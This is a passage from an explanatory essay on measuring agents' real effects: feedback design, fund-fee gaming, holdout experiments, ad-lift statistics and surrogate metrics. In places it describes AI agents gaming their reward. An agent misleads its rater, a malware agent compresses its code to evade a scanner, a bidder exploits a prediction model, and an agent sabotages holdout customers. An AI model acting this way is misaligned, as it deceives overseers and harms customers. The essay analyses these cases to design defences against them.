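Hindsight feedback is therefore the better choice when the main risk is that the agent will mislead the rater, the task is short, and the agent can't tamper with the evidence of the outcome. Shopping advice about listed features fits this description. Foresight feedback is better when the agent acts over many steps and can influence the final measurement, as long as the overseer understands each step and doesn't depend on the agent for the facts. By this standard, the clinics' manager is a poor overseer. An independent specialist with the product's documentation would be better but would cost much more per step.

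Some ways of making the overseer smarter bring the problem back. Farquhar and colleagues consider using a prediction market to estimate how well an action will turn out. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality, expect the agent to earn a high reward, and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve the hint without knowing it was there.

An agent trained with MONA also misses good strategies that nobody can recognize in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts at first took for a mistake and later admired. An overseer rating moves one by one would probably have given it a low rating. In January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. But they warned against using a monitor as part of an outcome reward. For example, an agent trained against a malware scanner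 may learn to compress its malicious code so that the scanner misses it.

A company can still use outcomes without rewarding the agent for them. It can have overseers approve each step, keep renewals and returns out of the training data, and use those figures later to see which overseers were too easily impressed. But the loan experiment suggests that the old incentive will return if the company rewards overseers for predicting renewals.

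### Strategies whose alternative nobody sees

Neither kind of feedback helps much with the advice to sell to hospitals. An overseer can judge whether the argument sounds convincing, but these agents are good at writing persuasively. In hindsight, the overseer can see how selling to hospitals went, but not how selling to clinics would have gone.

The vendor could ask the agent to turn its strategy into forecasts, such as the chance that 40 hospitals will sign up by June. But if the vendor follows the agent's advice to sell to hospitals, the forecasts about clinics never resolve. The agent can also choose its advice to suit its score. If selling to hospitals is equally likely to succeed or fail, and selling to clinics is almost certain to bring mediocre results, an agent rewarded by the Brier score should recommend clinics, because it can forecast those results more confidently.

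Foster and Young (2010), in *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers*, proved that no pay scheme can separate skilled fund managers from unskilled ones from their returns alone. This is true even though investing looks like a much easier case, since the results are exact amounts of money and a market index gives a fair idea of what investors would have earned otherwise.

For example, a manager with no skill might make a bet each year that has a 10 percent chance of losing everything and otherwise gains 11.1 percent. On average, the bet neither makes nor loses money ($0.9 \times 1.111 = 1$). The chance of five good years in a row is $0.9^5$, or 59 percent. Out of 100 such managers, about 59 can show five years of steady gains that turned each $100 into $169, and the other 41 have lost all their clients' money.

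More modest records are even easier to fake. A fair bet that multiplies money by $m$ can succeed with a probability of up to $1/m$. A skilled manager who beats the market by 3 percent a year for five years leaves the client with 1.16 times what the market would have paid, and an unskilled manager can match that record 86 percent of the time. To push the chance of a fake below 5 percent, clients would have to demand more than 20 times what the market would have paid.

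The same pattern can appear wherever an agent can make small, regular gains by risking a rare disaster. A purchasing agent can save money every year by cutting the stock of spare parts, until a machine breaks and the factory stops for a month. A sales agent can win customers by promising unlimited compensation for any data loss. In most years these agents look better than their more careful competitors, and a vendor that runs 100 of them can advertise the ones that haven't failed yet.

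### Delayed pay, clawbacks and penalties

Delaying pay until the risk has had time to show reduces what an unskilled manager can expect to earn, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the manager earns a fee of $2 for every good year and keeps it even if a crash follows. Over five years, the expected fee is $7.37. If the client holds all the money until the end and pays it only if there has been no crash, the expected fee falls to $5.90. A clawback, which takes back earlier fees after a crash, has the same effect here.

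A longer delay does less than it seems to, because the manager can change bets. The same bet has only a 35 percent chance of producing ten good years. But a manager who knows about the ten-year wait can switch to a bet that fails 5 percent of the time and otherwise gains 5.3 percent, which raises the chance of a clean record back to 60 percent.

A fine can take away more than the manager has earned. In the five-year example, a fine of more than $14.42 for a crash would make the bet unprofitable. It would also penalize skilled managers who had bad luck, and some of them would turn down the job. Foster and Young found that unskilled managers can still capture a substantial share of the fees under outright penalties. *Are fund managers incentivised to ignore stock market jumps* nevertheless recommends that regulators consider negative fees after very poor results. In its model, pay that rises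 with gains but doesn't fall with losses can lead managers to ignore the risk of a crash, especially if they expect to leave within a few years. Negative fees could well reduce reckless bets, even if they don't reveal which managers have skill.

Makarov and Plantin (2015), in *Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling*, are more optimistic about delay. In their model, a manager can secretly gamble to look skilled for a while, but investors eventually learn the truth. They designed a contract that removes the manager's reason to gamble by moving the pay dates according to cumulative performance and always promising at least as much as the manager could earn elsewhere. The usual hedge-fund contract, which pays a fee only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, generally doesn't remove that reason if investors can add and withdraw money.

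Their result doesn't justify a fixed delay of three or five years, and it holds only if the manager stays long enough for the truth to become known. A vendor that replaces its agent with a new model every few months doesn't meet that condition unless the vendor remains liable for what the old agent did.

Unlike a human manager, software can't turn down a job, so a developer can make an agent's training reward fall as far in a crash as the losses require. A fair bet then earns the agent nothing on average. This works only if the training data include crashes. If the risk of a crash is 10 percent each year, four years of records have about a two in three chance of containing no crash, and an agent trained on those records will learn that the bet never loses. The vendor's pay is a separate problem, because a vendor that collects fees in good years and goes bankrupt in a bad one is in the same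 position as the unskilled manager.

Foster and Young say that transparency about the manager's positions and strategies would help, because an investor who can see the bet doesn't have to wait for it to fail. A company can check a purchasing agent in a similar way by looking at which spare parts it has stopped ordering, or by running a copy of the agent through a simulated breakdown. Both checks require access to the agent and its records, which a vendor that charges for results may not want to give.

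## Randomized experiments as a check on claimed results

Nobody can observe what a particular customer would have done without a sales agent, but a company can estimate the agent's effect by comparing large groups of customers with and without it. The groups have to be similar, which is hard to arrange when the agent chooses whom to approach. The company can solve this by tossing a coin for each customer and letting the agent write only to those who get heads. Both groups will then contain about the same share of loyal customers, bargain hunters and people who were going to renew anyway, and they will also be similar in ways that nobody thought to record. If the groups then buy different amounts, and the difference is too large to be chance, the agent caused it.

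A holdout is a randomly chosen group of customers that the agent must leave alone. Suppose the agent writes to 1,000 customers whose subscriptions are about to expire, 810 renew, and the vendor claims 810 sales. If 800 of another 1,000 such customers in the holdout also renew, the best estimate is that the agent caused 10 renewals. The margin of error is about 35 renewals either way, so the agent may have caused none.

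### Holding out people or regions

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, describe how Facebook runs such a test for an advertiser. The advertiser chooses a target audience, and Facebook randomly assigns each person to the test group or the holdout. As in Wernerfelt and colleagues' experiments, when the campaign wins an auction for someone in the holdout, that person sees the runner-up's ad, as they would have if the campaign didn't exist. Code on the advertiser's website reports purchases by both groups, whether or not the buyer clicked an ad.

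Many people in the test group never see the ad, because they don't open Facebook or because another advertiser wins. It may seem sensible to leave them out, but that would undo the coin toss. Take these invented results:

| Group | People | Buyers | Share who bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test group, saw the ad | 75,000 | 2,100 | 2.8% |
| Test group, did not see it | 25,000 | 200 | 0.8% |
| Holdout | 100,000 | 2,000 | 2.0% |

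The whole test group made 2,300 purchases and the holdout made 2,000, so the ad caused about 300 purchases. Among the 75,000 people who saw the ad, that raised the purchase rate by 0.4 percentage points. Comparing people who saw the ad with those who didn't gives an estimate of 2 points, five times as large, because people who spend a lot of time online see more ads and also buy more online.

A company can instead withhold an agent from whole regions, as eBay did with its search ads, and compare total sales. This needs no data on individuals, according to Haus' *Building An Incrementality Practice*. It also catches sales that a platform's test can miss. Haus' *The Meta Report* (2025) looked at brands that made at least a quarter of their sales outside their own web shops, such as on Amazon or in physical stores. About 32 percent of the effect of their Meta ads appeared in those places, where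 code on the brand's website can't record it.

The same method can compare two agents. Meta's automated Advantage+ campaigns had a reported return on ad spend 2.4 percent higher than that of manual campaigns, but their incremental return was 12 percent lower in Haus's head-to-head tests. Advantage+ was 9 percent ahead halfway through the tests, so a company that stopped then would have picked the less effective option.

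There are few regions to compare, and a storm or a factory closure can change a region's sales by more than the ads do. Holding out individual customers is usually better when the agent deals with people one at a time and the company can see everything they buy. Regions suit an agent that affects everyone in a market, for example by setting prices.

### How many people an experiment needs

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of sales per person, which measures how widely people's purchases vary. With $n$ people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the two averages vary with a standard error of

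$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

If the agent has no effect, a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction arises only 5 percent of the time, so that is the usual bar for calling a result real. To have an 80 percent chance of clearing the bar, the true difference $\delta$ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. Setting $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

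$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2.$$

*On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) gives typical figures for large American retailers that advertised with Yahoo. An ad campaign costs $0.14 per person, and the retailer's gross profit is half of sales. People spend $7 on average during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75, because most buy nothing and a few spend hundreds. The ads have to add $0.28 of sales per person to break even and $0.35 to earn a 25 percent return.

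| What the retailer wants to tell apart | Difference in sales per person | People in each group | Cost of the ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 25% return from no effect on sales | $0.35 | 720,000 | $101,000 |
| A 25% return from breaking even | $0.07 | 18 million | $2.5 million |
| A 10% return from breaking even | $0.028 | 113 million | $16 million |

The formula squares the ratio, so detecting a difference one fifth as large takes 25 times as many people. The experiment in the last row would need about two thirds of the population of the United States.

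Lewis and Rao analysed 25 real experiments by retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on ads. Ten were large enough to reliably distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that had no effect. Three could reliably distinguish a 50 percent return from a return of zero. None could distinguish a 10 percent return from zero, and even the most precise experiment would have had to be seven times larger to do so. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2015), the published version of the paper, reports a median confidence interval for the return that is more than 100 percentage points wide. A campaign with an estimated return of 25 percent might therefore have lost 25 percent or gained 75 percent. eBay's interval was about as wide, and it excluded zero only because the estimated loss was so large.

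The firms in these experiments were big and well known, and Lewis and Rao warn that the results may not apply to small firms or new products. Many of the experiments were also less precise than they could have been, because the advertisers had fixed budgets and other goals. Spending more per person improves precision. One retailer spent 11 cents per person in its first campaign and 39 cents in its second, and the standard error of the estimated return fell from 57 percentage points to 15. A more expensive campaign has to add more sales to earn the same return, and a larger effect is easier to detect against the same noise.

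Some of an AI vendor's claims are much easier to test than others. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If 80 percent of customers renew without the agent, a company needs about 1,000 customers in each group to find out whether the agent raises that share to 85 percent. If one stranger in 1,000 buys a subscription without the agent, the company needs almost 1.6 million strangers in each group to find out whether the agent raises that rate by a tenth. The company can therefore check the vendor's claims about renewals fairly quickly, but may never be able to check its claims about new customers.

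### What a holdout costs

Google's *Set up Conversion Lift based on users* warns advertisers that holding back ads can reduce their sales, and says most run only one or two such studies a year. The cost depends on whether the ads work. In the first row of the table above, a campaign with a 25 percent return earns 3.5 cents of net profit per person, so leaving out 720,000 people gives up about $25,000 in profit. If the ads have no effect, leaving those people out saves $101,000, provided the retailer doesn't spend the money on more ads for everyone else.

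With a smaller holdout, fewer people go without the ad, but the experiment needs more people overall. In *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), a study of 663 large experiments on Facebook, the median experiment held out 10 percent of its audience. With that split, telling a 25 percent return from no effect takes 4 million people, 400,000 of whom don't get the ad, compared with 1.44 million people in total for an even split. The median Facebook experiment had 7.4 million people, but most companies have far fewer customers.

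### Statistical methods without a holdout

Many firms compare people who saw an ad with people who didn't, instead of running an experiment. In 2008 the president of comScore, a measurement company, called this "straightforward" in the Harvard Business Review and reported a 300 percent improvement among people who had seen the ads. More careful analysts adjust for differences between the two groups, such as age, interests and past purchases.

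Researchers can use Facebook's experiments to test these adjustments. They set the holdout aside, estimate the ad's effect from the test group alone, as an ordinary advertiser would have to, and compare the estimate with the experimental result. Gordon and colleagues did this in 2018 with 15 experiments, and in half of them every method they tried was off by a factor of three.

The 2022 study repeated the exercise with far more experiments and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including Facebook's own prediction of whether that user would respond to the ad. It used two methods. Matching compared people who had been about equally likely to see the ad. Double machine learning predicted who would see the ad and who would buy, then tested whether the errors in the two predictions were related. The table gives the median increase in each kind of outcome among people who saw the ads.

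| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, mostly purchases | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the better method still made the ads look almost five times as effective as they were. Gordon and colleagues blame the data rather than the models. Facebook uses billions of separate auctions to decide who sees an ad, and it doesn't keep a full record of what it knew about the user and the competing bids in each one. Analysts can't adjust for the missing information, and advertisers have even less data than Facebook's own researchers.

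Small gaps in the data can cause large errors because the effect of an ad is tiny. Lewis and Rao consider an ad that costs half a cent per person and earns $30 on each sale it causes, so it breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000. If the people who see the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy than those who don't, that difference is 600 times the effect of the ad. Lewis and Rao call this very modest targeting, although ten points would be a lot for most products. Even a difference of a tenth of a point would be six times the effect.

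### Predicting what an experiment would have found

An advertiser that runs one or two experiments a year can't test every campaign, but an ad platform has the results of thousands of advertisers' experiments. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026) uses those results to predict what an experiment would have found for an untested campaign.

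The method uses each past experiment as one training example. The researchers use the holdout to calculate how many extra conversions the campaign caused per dollar. They then collect facts about the campaign that would be available without a holdout. Some are settings, such as its budget, audience and industry. Others are known only after it has run, such as the share of the audience that saw the ad, how many of them bought, and how many purchases last-click attribution credited to the ad. The researchers train a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the extra conversions per dollar from these facts. The platform can then use the model to estimate the effect of campaigns without a holdout.

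Last-click counts measure an ad's effect poorly, but they can help predict it. In the Meta data, the last-click figure was on average 1.2 times the true figure for online shops, 1.5 times for retailers and 2 times for travel companies. A model trained on enough experiments can learn to halve a travel company's count and cut an online shop's by much less. TikTok used the same principle to correct its daily figures.

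Gordon and colleagues tested PIE on 2,226 results from Meta experiments. They measured its accuracy by $R^2$, the share of the variation in true effects that the predictions account for. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

| Information used | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Seven-day last-click count, taken at face value | 0.19 |
| PIE with campaign settings only | 0.35 |
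| PIE with settings and total conversions | 0.46 |
| PIE with settings, total conversions and seven-day last-click count | 0.85 |
| PIE with everything | 0.88 |

The gap between 0.19 and 0.88 somewhat overstates PIE's advantage. Even multiplying every last-click count by a single correction factor would have removed some of the error, and for online shops the raw count already scored 0.90. The difference also shrinks when a manager only has to decide whether a campaign was worth its cost. With the bar for success set at the median campaign, PIE led to the wrong decision on final steps such as purchases in about 12 percent of cases, compared with about 19 percent for last-click counts. Most of the last-click errors classified unsuccessful campaigns as successful.

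PIE depends on three conditions. The facts about a campaign have to look the same with or without a holdout, which is usually true because people who see the ads don't know about the experiment. Campaigns with experiments have to resemble those without. And the relationship between the facts and the true effect has to stay the same.

The last two conditions can easily fail. When the model was tested on advertisers absent from its training data, $R^2$ fell from 0.87 to 0.72. The lower figure is probably the safer estimate, because the 2,226 results come from only 998 experiments, so in the ordinary test the model could be trained on one result and tested on another from the same experiment. Leaving travel companies out of the training data lowered $R^2$ on travel campaigns from 0.81 to 0.56. For small advertisers, $R^2$ fell from 0.86 to 0.30, though the data contained only 55 results from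 them.

When Gordon and colleagues used campaigns from 2019 to predict those from 2020, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.60. All the experiments had started between November 2019 and March 2020, so the change from the weeks before Christmas to the weeks after was enough to remove a good part of the model's accuracy.

The researchers recommend that platforms keep running small experiments without the advertisers' involvement, to cover new kinds of campaign and keep the data fresh. The method also needs many experimental results to learn from. With 50, $R^2$ was 0.37, and it took 400 to reach 0.72. Few companies other than the platforms could collect that many. One of the three researchers works at Meta, and the other two hold positions at Amazon, which already uses a version of PIE.

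### When the prediction becomes the target

Gordon and colleagues tested PIE on campaigns that nobody had used its predictions to manage. Their tests therefore don't show what would happen if a bidding program were rewarded based on those predictions, but the accuracy scores give a reason to worry. Adding the seven-day last-click count as a predictor raised $R^2$ from 0.46 to 0.85, so the predictions rely heavily on a number that a bidding program can increase directly.

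Suppose last-click counting credits a hotel chain's campaign with 100 bookings, of which it caused 50. A model that has learned to halve travel companies' last-click counts correctly predicts 50. The bidder then moves the same budget to people already comparing room prices on the chain's website. The campaign now gets credit for 160 bookings and causes 30, but the model still halves the count and predicts 80. The predicted effect has risen while the true effect has fallen, which would be reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it.

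A real PIE model would have other data, and the hotel's total bookings might reveal the shift. But the model could learn to recognize such campaigns only if its training experiments included some. The platform would therefore have to keep running new experiments on the campaigns that the model's predictions steer. If the predicted effects on those campaigns start to exceed the measured ones, the bidder is exploiting an error in the model, and the platform can retrain the model before the error grows.

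### Meta's incremental attribution

Meta already offers something close to this. Its incremental attribution setting, which became generally available in June 2025, steers ads towards purchases that a model predicts would not happen without the ads. Meta trained the model on past Conversion Lift studies, the user-level holdouts described above, and Gordon and colleagues write that the setting works similarly to PIE.

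According to Adegbola's *Meta expands ad attribution tools to boost campaign performance*, Meta first announced an average improvement of 20 percent among advertisers who tried the setting. It later reported 46 percent, based on 37 of its own lift studies between July and October 2024. In one success story, reported by PPC Land, the best version of the setting returned 3.3 times as much per dollar as the makeup brand Laura Geller's usual campaign. These figures are much better evidence than attributed sales because they come from experiments, but Meta ran the experiments and sells the setting.

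The outside evidence was weaker at first. By July 2025, the setting had outperformed standard attribution in only 43 percent of the tests Haus ran comparing the two. Haus has since reported that the setting did worse than standard attribution in the first year and about a quarter better in the second. The 80 percent interval for the first year ran from 0.58 to 1.10 times the return of the standard setting, so the two may have been equally good. For the second year, it ran from 1.11 to 1.43 times.

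Part of the improvement came from a change in which brands ran the tests. More of the second year's tests came from brands that sold only through their own shops, which did 1.38 times as well with the setting that year. Brands that also sold elsewhere did 1.02 times as well. Both groups had improved, though, so the change in brands can't explain all of it. Haus also combined tests that ran both settings side by side with equal budgets and comparisons between a brand's separate tests of each setting. In those comparisons, other things may have changed between tests.

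So optimizing for predicted incremental sales now seems to work better than optimizing for attributed sales, at least for some brands. To find out whether bidders are exploiting the prediction, someone would have to compare the incremental sales that Meta's model predicts for these campaigns with those measured in an experiment, and repeat the comparison as the bidders keep learning. Haus reasonably left Meta's reported figures out of its analysis, because they can't show which setting earns more.

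### Contamination between the groups

An experiment underestimates the agent's effect if the agent reaches people in the holdout. This used to happen often in online advertising because many systems recognized a browser rather than a person, so someone could be in the holdout on a laptop and in the test group on a phone. If a fifth of the holdout sees the ad anyway, the measured difference shrinks to 80 percent of the true one, and the company needs 56 percent more people to detect it. Gordon and colleagues note that Facebook largely avoids the problem because people log in on every device.

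The groups can also affect each other without anyone seeing the wrong ad. For the mobile game developer whose paid installs lifted its games in the app store rankings, an experiment would understate the effect. When customers compete for something scarce, an experiment overstates it. Suppose a hotel would sell all 100 of its rooms anyway, and an agent writes to half of the people who are interested. They book sooner and get 60 rooms, which leaves 40 for the holdout. The agent gets credit for 20 extra bookings, but the hotel is no fuller than it would have been. A regional experiment would avoid this error, as long as guests from different regions don't compete for the same rooms.

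Gordon and colleagues don't expect much spillover in Facebook's ad experiments, though they acknowledge that nobody can test for every form of it. Spillover is a greater risk with sales and support agents, whose customers often draw on the same stock, discounts and staff time.

An agent could also contaminate the experiment to increase its reward. If the vendor's pay depends on how much more the test group buys than the holdout, the agent gains as much from losing a sale in the holdout as from making one in the test group. An agent that knew which customers were in the holdout could answer their support requests slowly or give discounts to other customers instead. This is also inference, but the precautions are simple. The company can draw the groups itself, hide the list from the agent as far as possible, and have someone else serve the holdout.

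### Platforms that run their own tests

With Conversion Lift, Facebook sells the ads and also assigns people to the groups, delivers the ads, collects the purchase data and calculates the result. In November 2020 it disclosed that a bug in its testing system had given advertisers wrong conversion figures for about a year. The random assignment was presumably sound, but advertisers had no easy way to notice that the counts were wrong.

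Some parts of a platform's test are easy for others to check. In the 2022 study, Gordon and colleagues compared the planned split between test group and holdout with the actual split in each experiment. At the usual 5 percent significance level, about 5 percent of experiments should fail this check by chance if the randomization works, and 5 percent did. An advertiser can run the same check with two numbers from its own report. But it would not have detected the 2020 bug, which affected the purchase counts rather than the groups. Gordon and colleagues avoided that bug only because they took their data from an earlier point in Facebook's system.

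An advertiser needs its own sales records to check the purchases a platform reports. If it can identify its customers, it can use the method Konitzer recommends and draw the holdout from its own customer list. Otherwise, it can switch the ads off in some regions and count the sales its own tills and warehouses record there. The regional estimate will usually be less precise, so a modest disagreement with the platform's figure is only weak evidence of an error. If the platform reports a 20 percent increase in sales but sales don't fall in the regions without ads, the advertiser has good reason to ask for the underlying counts.

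## Long experiments and short-run substitutes

Even a well-run experiment measures an agent's effect only for as long as the experiment lasts. A support agent that closes conversations quickly may save money this month and lose customers over the next year, and a two-week test would record only the saving. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a daylong workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities discussed this problem. Everyone agreed that platforms care most about results over a quarter or a year but can't run ordinary experiments for that long. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less.

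During a longer test, engineers have to maintain two versions of the product for longer, and other teams can't run their own tests on the same people. The agent may also change during the test. If it learns from new data every night, a year-long test measures the effect of a series of agents rather than the one the company started with.

### How a surrogate index works

Companies therefore rely on surrogates, short-run measurements that predict long-run effects. The simplest is an early reading of the same metric, such as viewing over the first two weeks instead of two months. A surrogate index is a model that combines several early measurements into one prediction of the long-run outcome.

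Suppose the company that sells software to dental clinics wants to know within two weeks whether a new onboarding agent will increase renewals a year later. Using data from last year's customers, it fits a model that predicts renewal from early logins, messages and purchases. It then gives the agent to a random half of its new customers. After two weeks, it uses the model to predict each new customer's chance of renewing and compares the two groups' averages.

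*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. The company has to assign the agent at random, or in a way that is as good as random once it accounts for customers' backgrounds. The relationship between early behaviour and renewal has to be the same for last year's customers as for this year's, which statisticians call comparability. The hardest condition is surrogacy. Once the company knows a customer's early behaviour and background, knowing whether the customer had the agent must not improve its prediction of renewal. Chen (2026), in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, writes the condition for averages as

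$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T, S, X] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S, X],$$

where $Y$ is the long-run outcome, $T$ records who had the agent, $S$ is the early behaviour and $X$ is the customer's background.

When surrogacy fails, an index can get the direction of an effect wrong. In this example, the onboarding agent sends daily reminders that get people to log in but also irritate them. The figures are invented, with 1,000 customers in each group, and the index uses only logins.

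| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who log in often | 500 | 700 |
| Share of them who renew | 80% | 65% |
| Customers who log in rarely | 500 | 300 |
| Share of them who renew | 40% | 30% |
| Renewals the index predicts | 600 | 680 |
| Actual renewals | 600 | 545 |

The index's 80 and 40 percent figures come from last year's customers, who got no reminders. It predicts 80 extra renewals, but the agent actually reduces renewals by 55. This is called the surrogate paradox. Another early measurement, such as how many customers mute the reminders, might have revealed the irritation.

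An index can also fail when the agent affects renewals only through early behaviour. In an example from Chen, $U$ is an unmeasured trait, such as a customer's enthusiasm, and $T$ is 1 for customers with the agent and 0 for those without. Early use is $S = T + U$ and later use is $Y = S + U$, so the agent raises both by 1. Last year's customers had no agent, so $S$ equalled $U$ and their later use was always twice their early use. An index trained on their data predicts that the agent will raise later use by 2, double the true effect, because it attributes the direct effect of enthusiasm on later use to early use. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment on ads at the music service Pandora, in which estimates from ordinary user data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

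### How often effects reverse

Reversals seem to be rare in practice. Most of the workshop's participants did not consider them a common problem and thought published research overstates the problem because reversals make interesting papers. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction later became significant in the other.

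Netflix has published more detailed figures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, took 1,098 test groups from 200 experiments on Netflix's personalization algorithms. They used 14 days of data to predict the effect over 63 days, then checked whether the prediction and the actual result led to the same conclusion: a significant gain, a significant loss or neither. The conclusions matched about 95 percent of the time.

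That figure sounds better than it is, because most changes to a product make no detectable difference. About 79 percent of the two-month results were not significant, so always predicting "no effect" would have been right just as often. The paper's figures also don't quite fit together. It reports that 86.5 percent of the two-week predictions were not significant, which means at least 7.5 percent of the conclusions must have differed.

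Of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the two-week prediction, 79 percent also passed at two months, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. The prediction identified 65 percent of all the changes that passed at two months. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing about a third of the good changes can be worth it, because Netflix would need about 53 percent more tests to make up for them, and shortening tests from two months to two weeks leaves room for up to four times as many. Their argument assumes that Netflix's staff have enough good ideas to test.

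The comparison was also fairly easy to pass, because the 63-day outcome was a daily average that included the 14 days used to predict it, and two months is too short for some reversals to appear.

An effect can also keep its direction but change size enough to matter. At Pinterest, a badge feature raised the number of daily users by 7 percent soon after the test began, but by only 2.5 percent later. At Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could more than double between two months and a year. A company that weighs ad revenue against lost listeners could make the wrong choice even if the direction of the effect in its short test was correct.

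The reassuring evidence leaves out the worst changes, because companies usually stop an experiment early if the change is obviously bad and save long experiments for important features. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop over time.

### Experiments on content quality

The workshop's participants named three situations where reversals are more common. Games can extract more money from players now but drive them away later. Some pricing tests mislead because some customers book further ahead of their stay than others. The third situation, which has the most public examples, is a change to how a platform judges the quality or relevance of what it shows.

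Facebook's ranking includes terms that demote posts its software classifies as low quality. The company gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of these terms, and removing the ones aimed at clickbait and "ad farms" had the largest effect. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, with about 0.4 percent more views of posts, but after two years they were less active.

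YouTube made the opposite change when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a holdout group. Facebook saw the same pattern when it sent people only relevant notifications. They spent less time on Facebook at first, but more than the comparison group after a year.

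An experiment at Microsoft's search engine Bing suggests a mechanism. Engineers deliberately made the results less relevant. Users worked harder to refine their queries, which a short-run metric could easily count as engagement, but they gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often. Someone who keeps opening disappointing posts may learn to distrust a feed in the same way, but too slowly for a two-week test to detect.

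Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) took the Facebook and YouTube quality results in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* from an internal document and two books. They give no margins of error and don't report the size of Facebook's two-year decline. But many participants in their workshop, which included people from seven large platforms, had found that low-quality items tend to attract more engagement, which would lead a short-run metric to favour the wrong feed.

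### Choosing a surrogate from past experiments

A company with records of many past experiments can check which early metrics predicted the long-run effects. Netflix used 123 past tests to justify replacing one of its proxies, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025). Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' study preferred this approach over learning an index from ordinary customer data, but few platforms have enough long experiments for it.

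Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, developed a version of the approach using 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. They predict a new test's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days by finding past experiments whose effects followed a similar path over those 20 days and fitting a model to what happened next. Because the method predicts long-term effects from short-term effects, it doesn't need surrogacy. If the early gains from reminders usually fade, that pattern will appear in past experiments with reminders. They report better predictions than competing methods on DoorDash's data, but there may be no similar past experiments for a new kind of agent.

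Past experiments can also mislead because chance differences between the groups can affect both clicks and profit. If a few big spenders happen to land in the treatment group, its clicks and profit both go up, even if the treatment did nothing. Clicks then seem to predict profit across experiments. Researchers at Netflix, Google and elsewhere have developed ways to estimate this shared error and subtract it.

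Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, found that the subtraction can make it harder to choose a proxy. In his example, candidate A's true effects have a covariance of 1.0 with those of the long-run metric, and candidate B's have a covariance of 0.8. Shared error adds 1.0 to A's covariance and 0.4 to B's, so the company observes 2.0 and 1.2. Subtracting the error gives the correct values but narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.2. The noise from having a limited number of experiments stays the same, so the company needs 16 times as many experiments to rank the two as reliably as before.

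Provenzano tested this with 69 candidate proxies and 262 experiments from the online retailer Zalando. In simulations based on those data, the uncorrected method ranked 82 percent of proxy pairs correctly. The most aggressive correction lowered that to 64 percent, while a mild one, which accounted for noise in the proxy but left in the shared error, raised it to 85 percent.

This works only if proxies with more shared error also tend to be better proxies, as they were at Zalando. Clickbait could break that pattern. People who click more may also buy more, so clicks and purchases would share error even though a misleading headline raises clicks and lowers purchases. Zalando's long-run metric covered only profit during the experiment and the following four weeks. Even over that short period, true effects accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in measured profit effects.

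Sometimes a company can observe the outcome it wants during the test, but only with a lot of noise. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines that outcome with a proxy metric and gives the outcome more weight as the experiment gets larger. In data from 15 Netflix tests, the best mix for 5 million people per group was 52 percent clicks (the proxy) and 48 percent plays (the outcome). Below about 2 million people it was all clicks, and at 25 million it was about 90 percent plays.

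Chou's simulations also show why a larger experiment can't make up for a poor proxy. Larger experiments made a company that looked only at the proxy more likely to launch a change that had no effect on the real outcome. Such changes often did affect the proxy, and more data made that effect easier to detect.

Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes scoring each proxy from 0 to 1:

$$R = 0.6\,C + 0.2\,D + 0.2\,(1 - F).$$

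$C$ is the correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on the long-run outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. $D$ is how often the two effects have the same sign. $F$ is how often the proxy's effect within a group of users has the opposite sign to the overall long-run effect. Including $F$ is useful because a proxy can be right on average but wrong for new customers or heavy users.

The test of the score is much weaker than its headline result suggests. The best proxies led to the right launch decision 98.4 percent of the time. Amudala made 80 simulated experiments from two public datasets, and the long-run effect was positive in all 50 from one and in 29 of the 30 from the other. The best proxies led to a launch every time, so launching everything without a proxy would have scored just as well. Choosing the proxy by correlation alone also gave the same result.

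A company may not notice that its index has failed. Chen tested this on a retailer's email experiment with 64,000 customers, with an index that used early signals to predict purchases. The index was off by about 25 percent, and its 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect only 7 percent of the time. A diagnostic test that compared the index with a more robust estimate detected the failure in 11 percent of trials. On an advertising dataset with 14 million users, the same kind of failure was large enough to detect.

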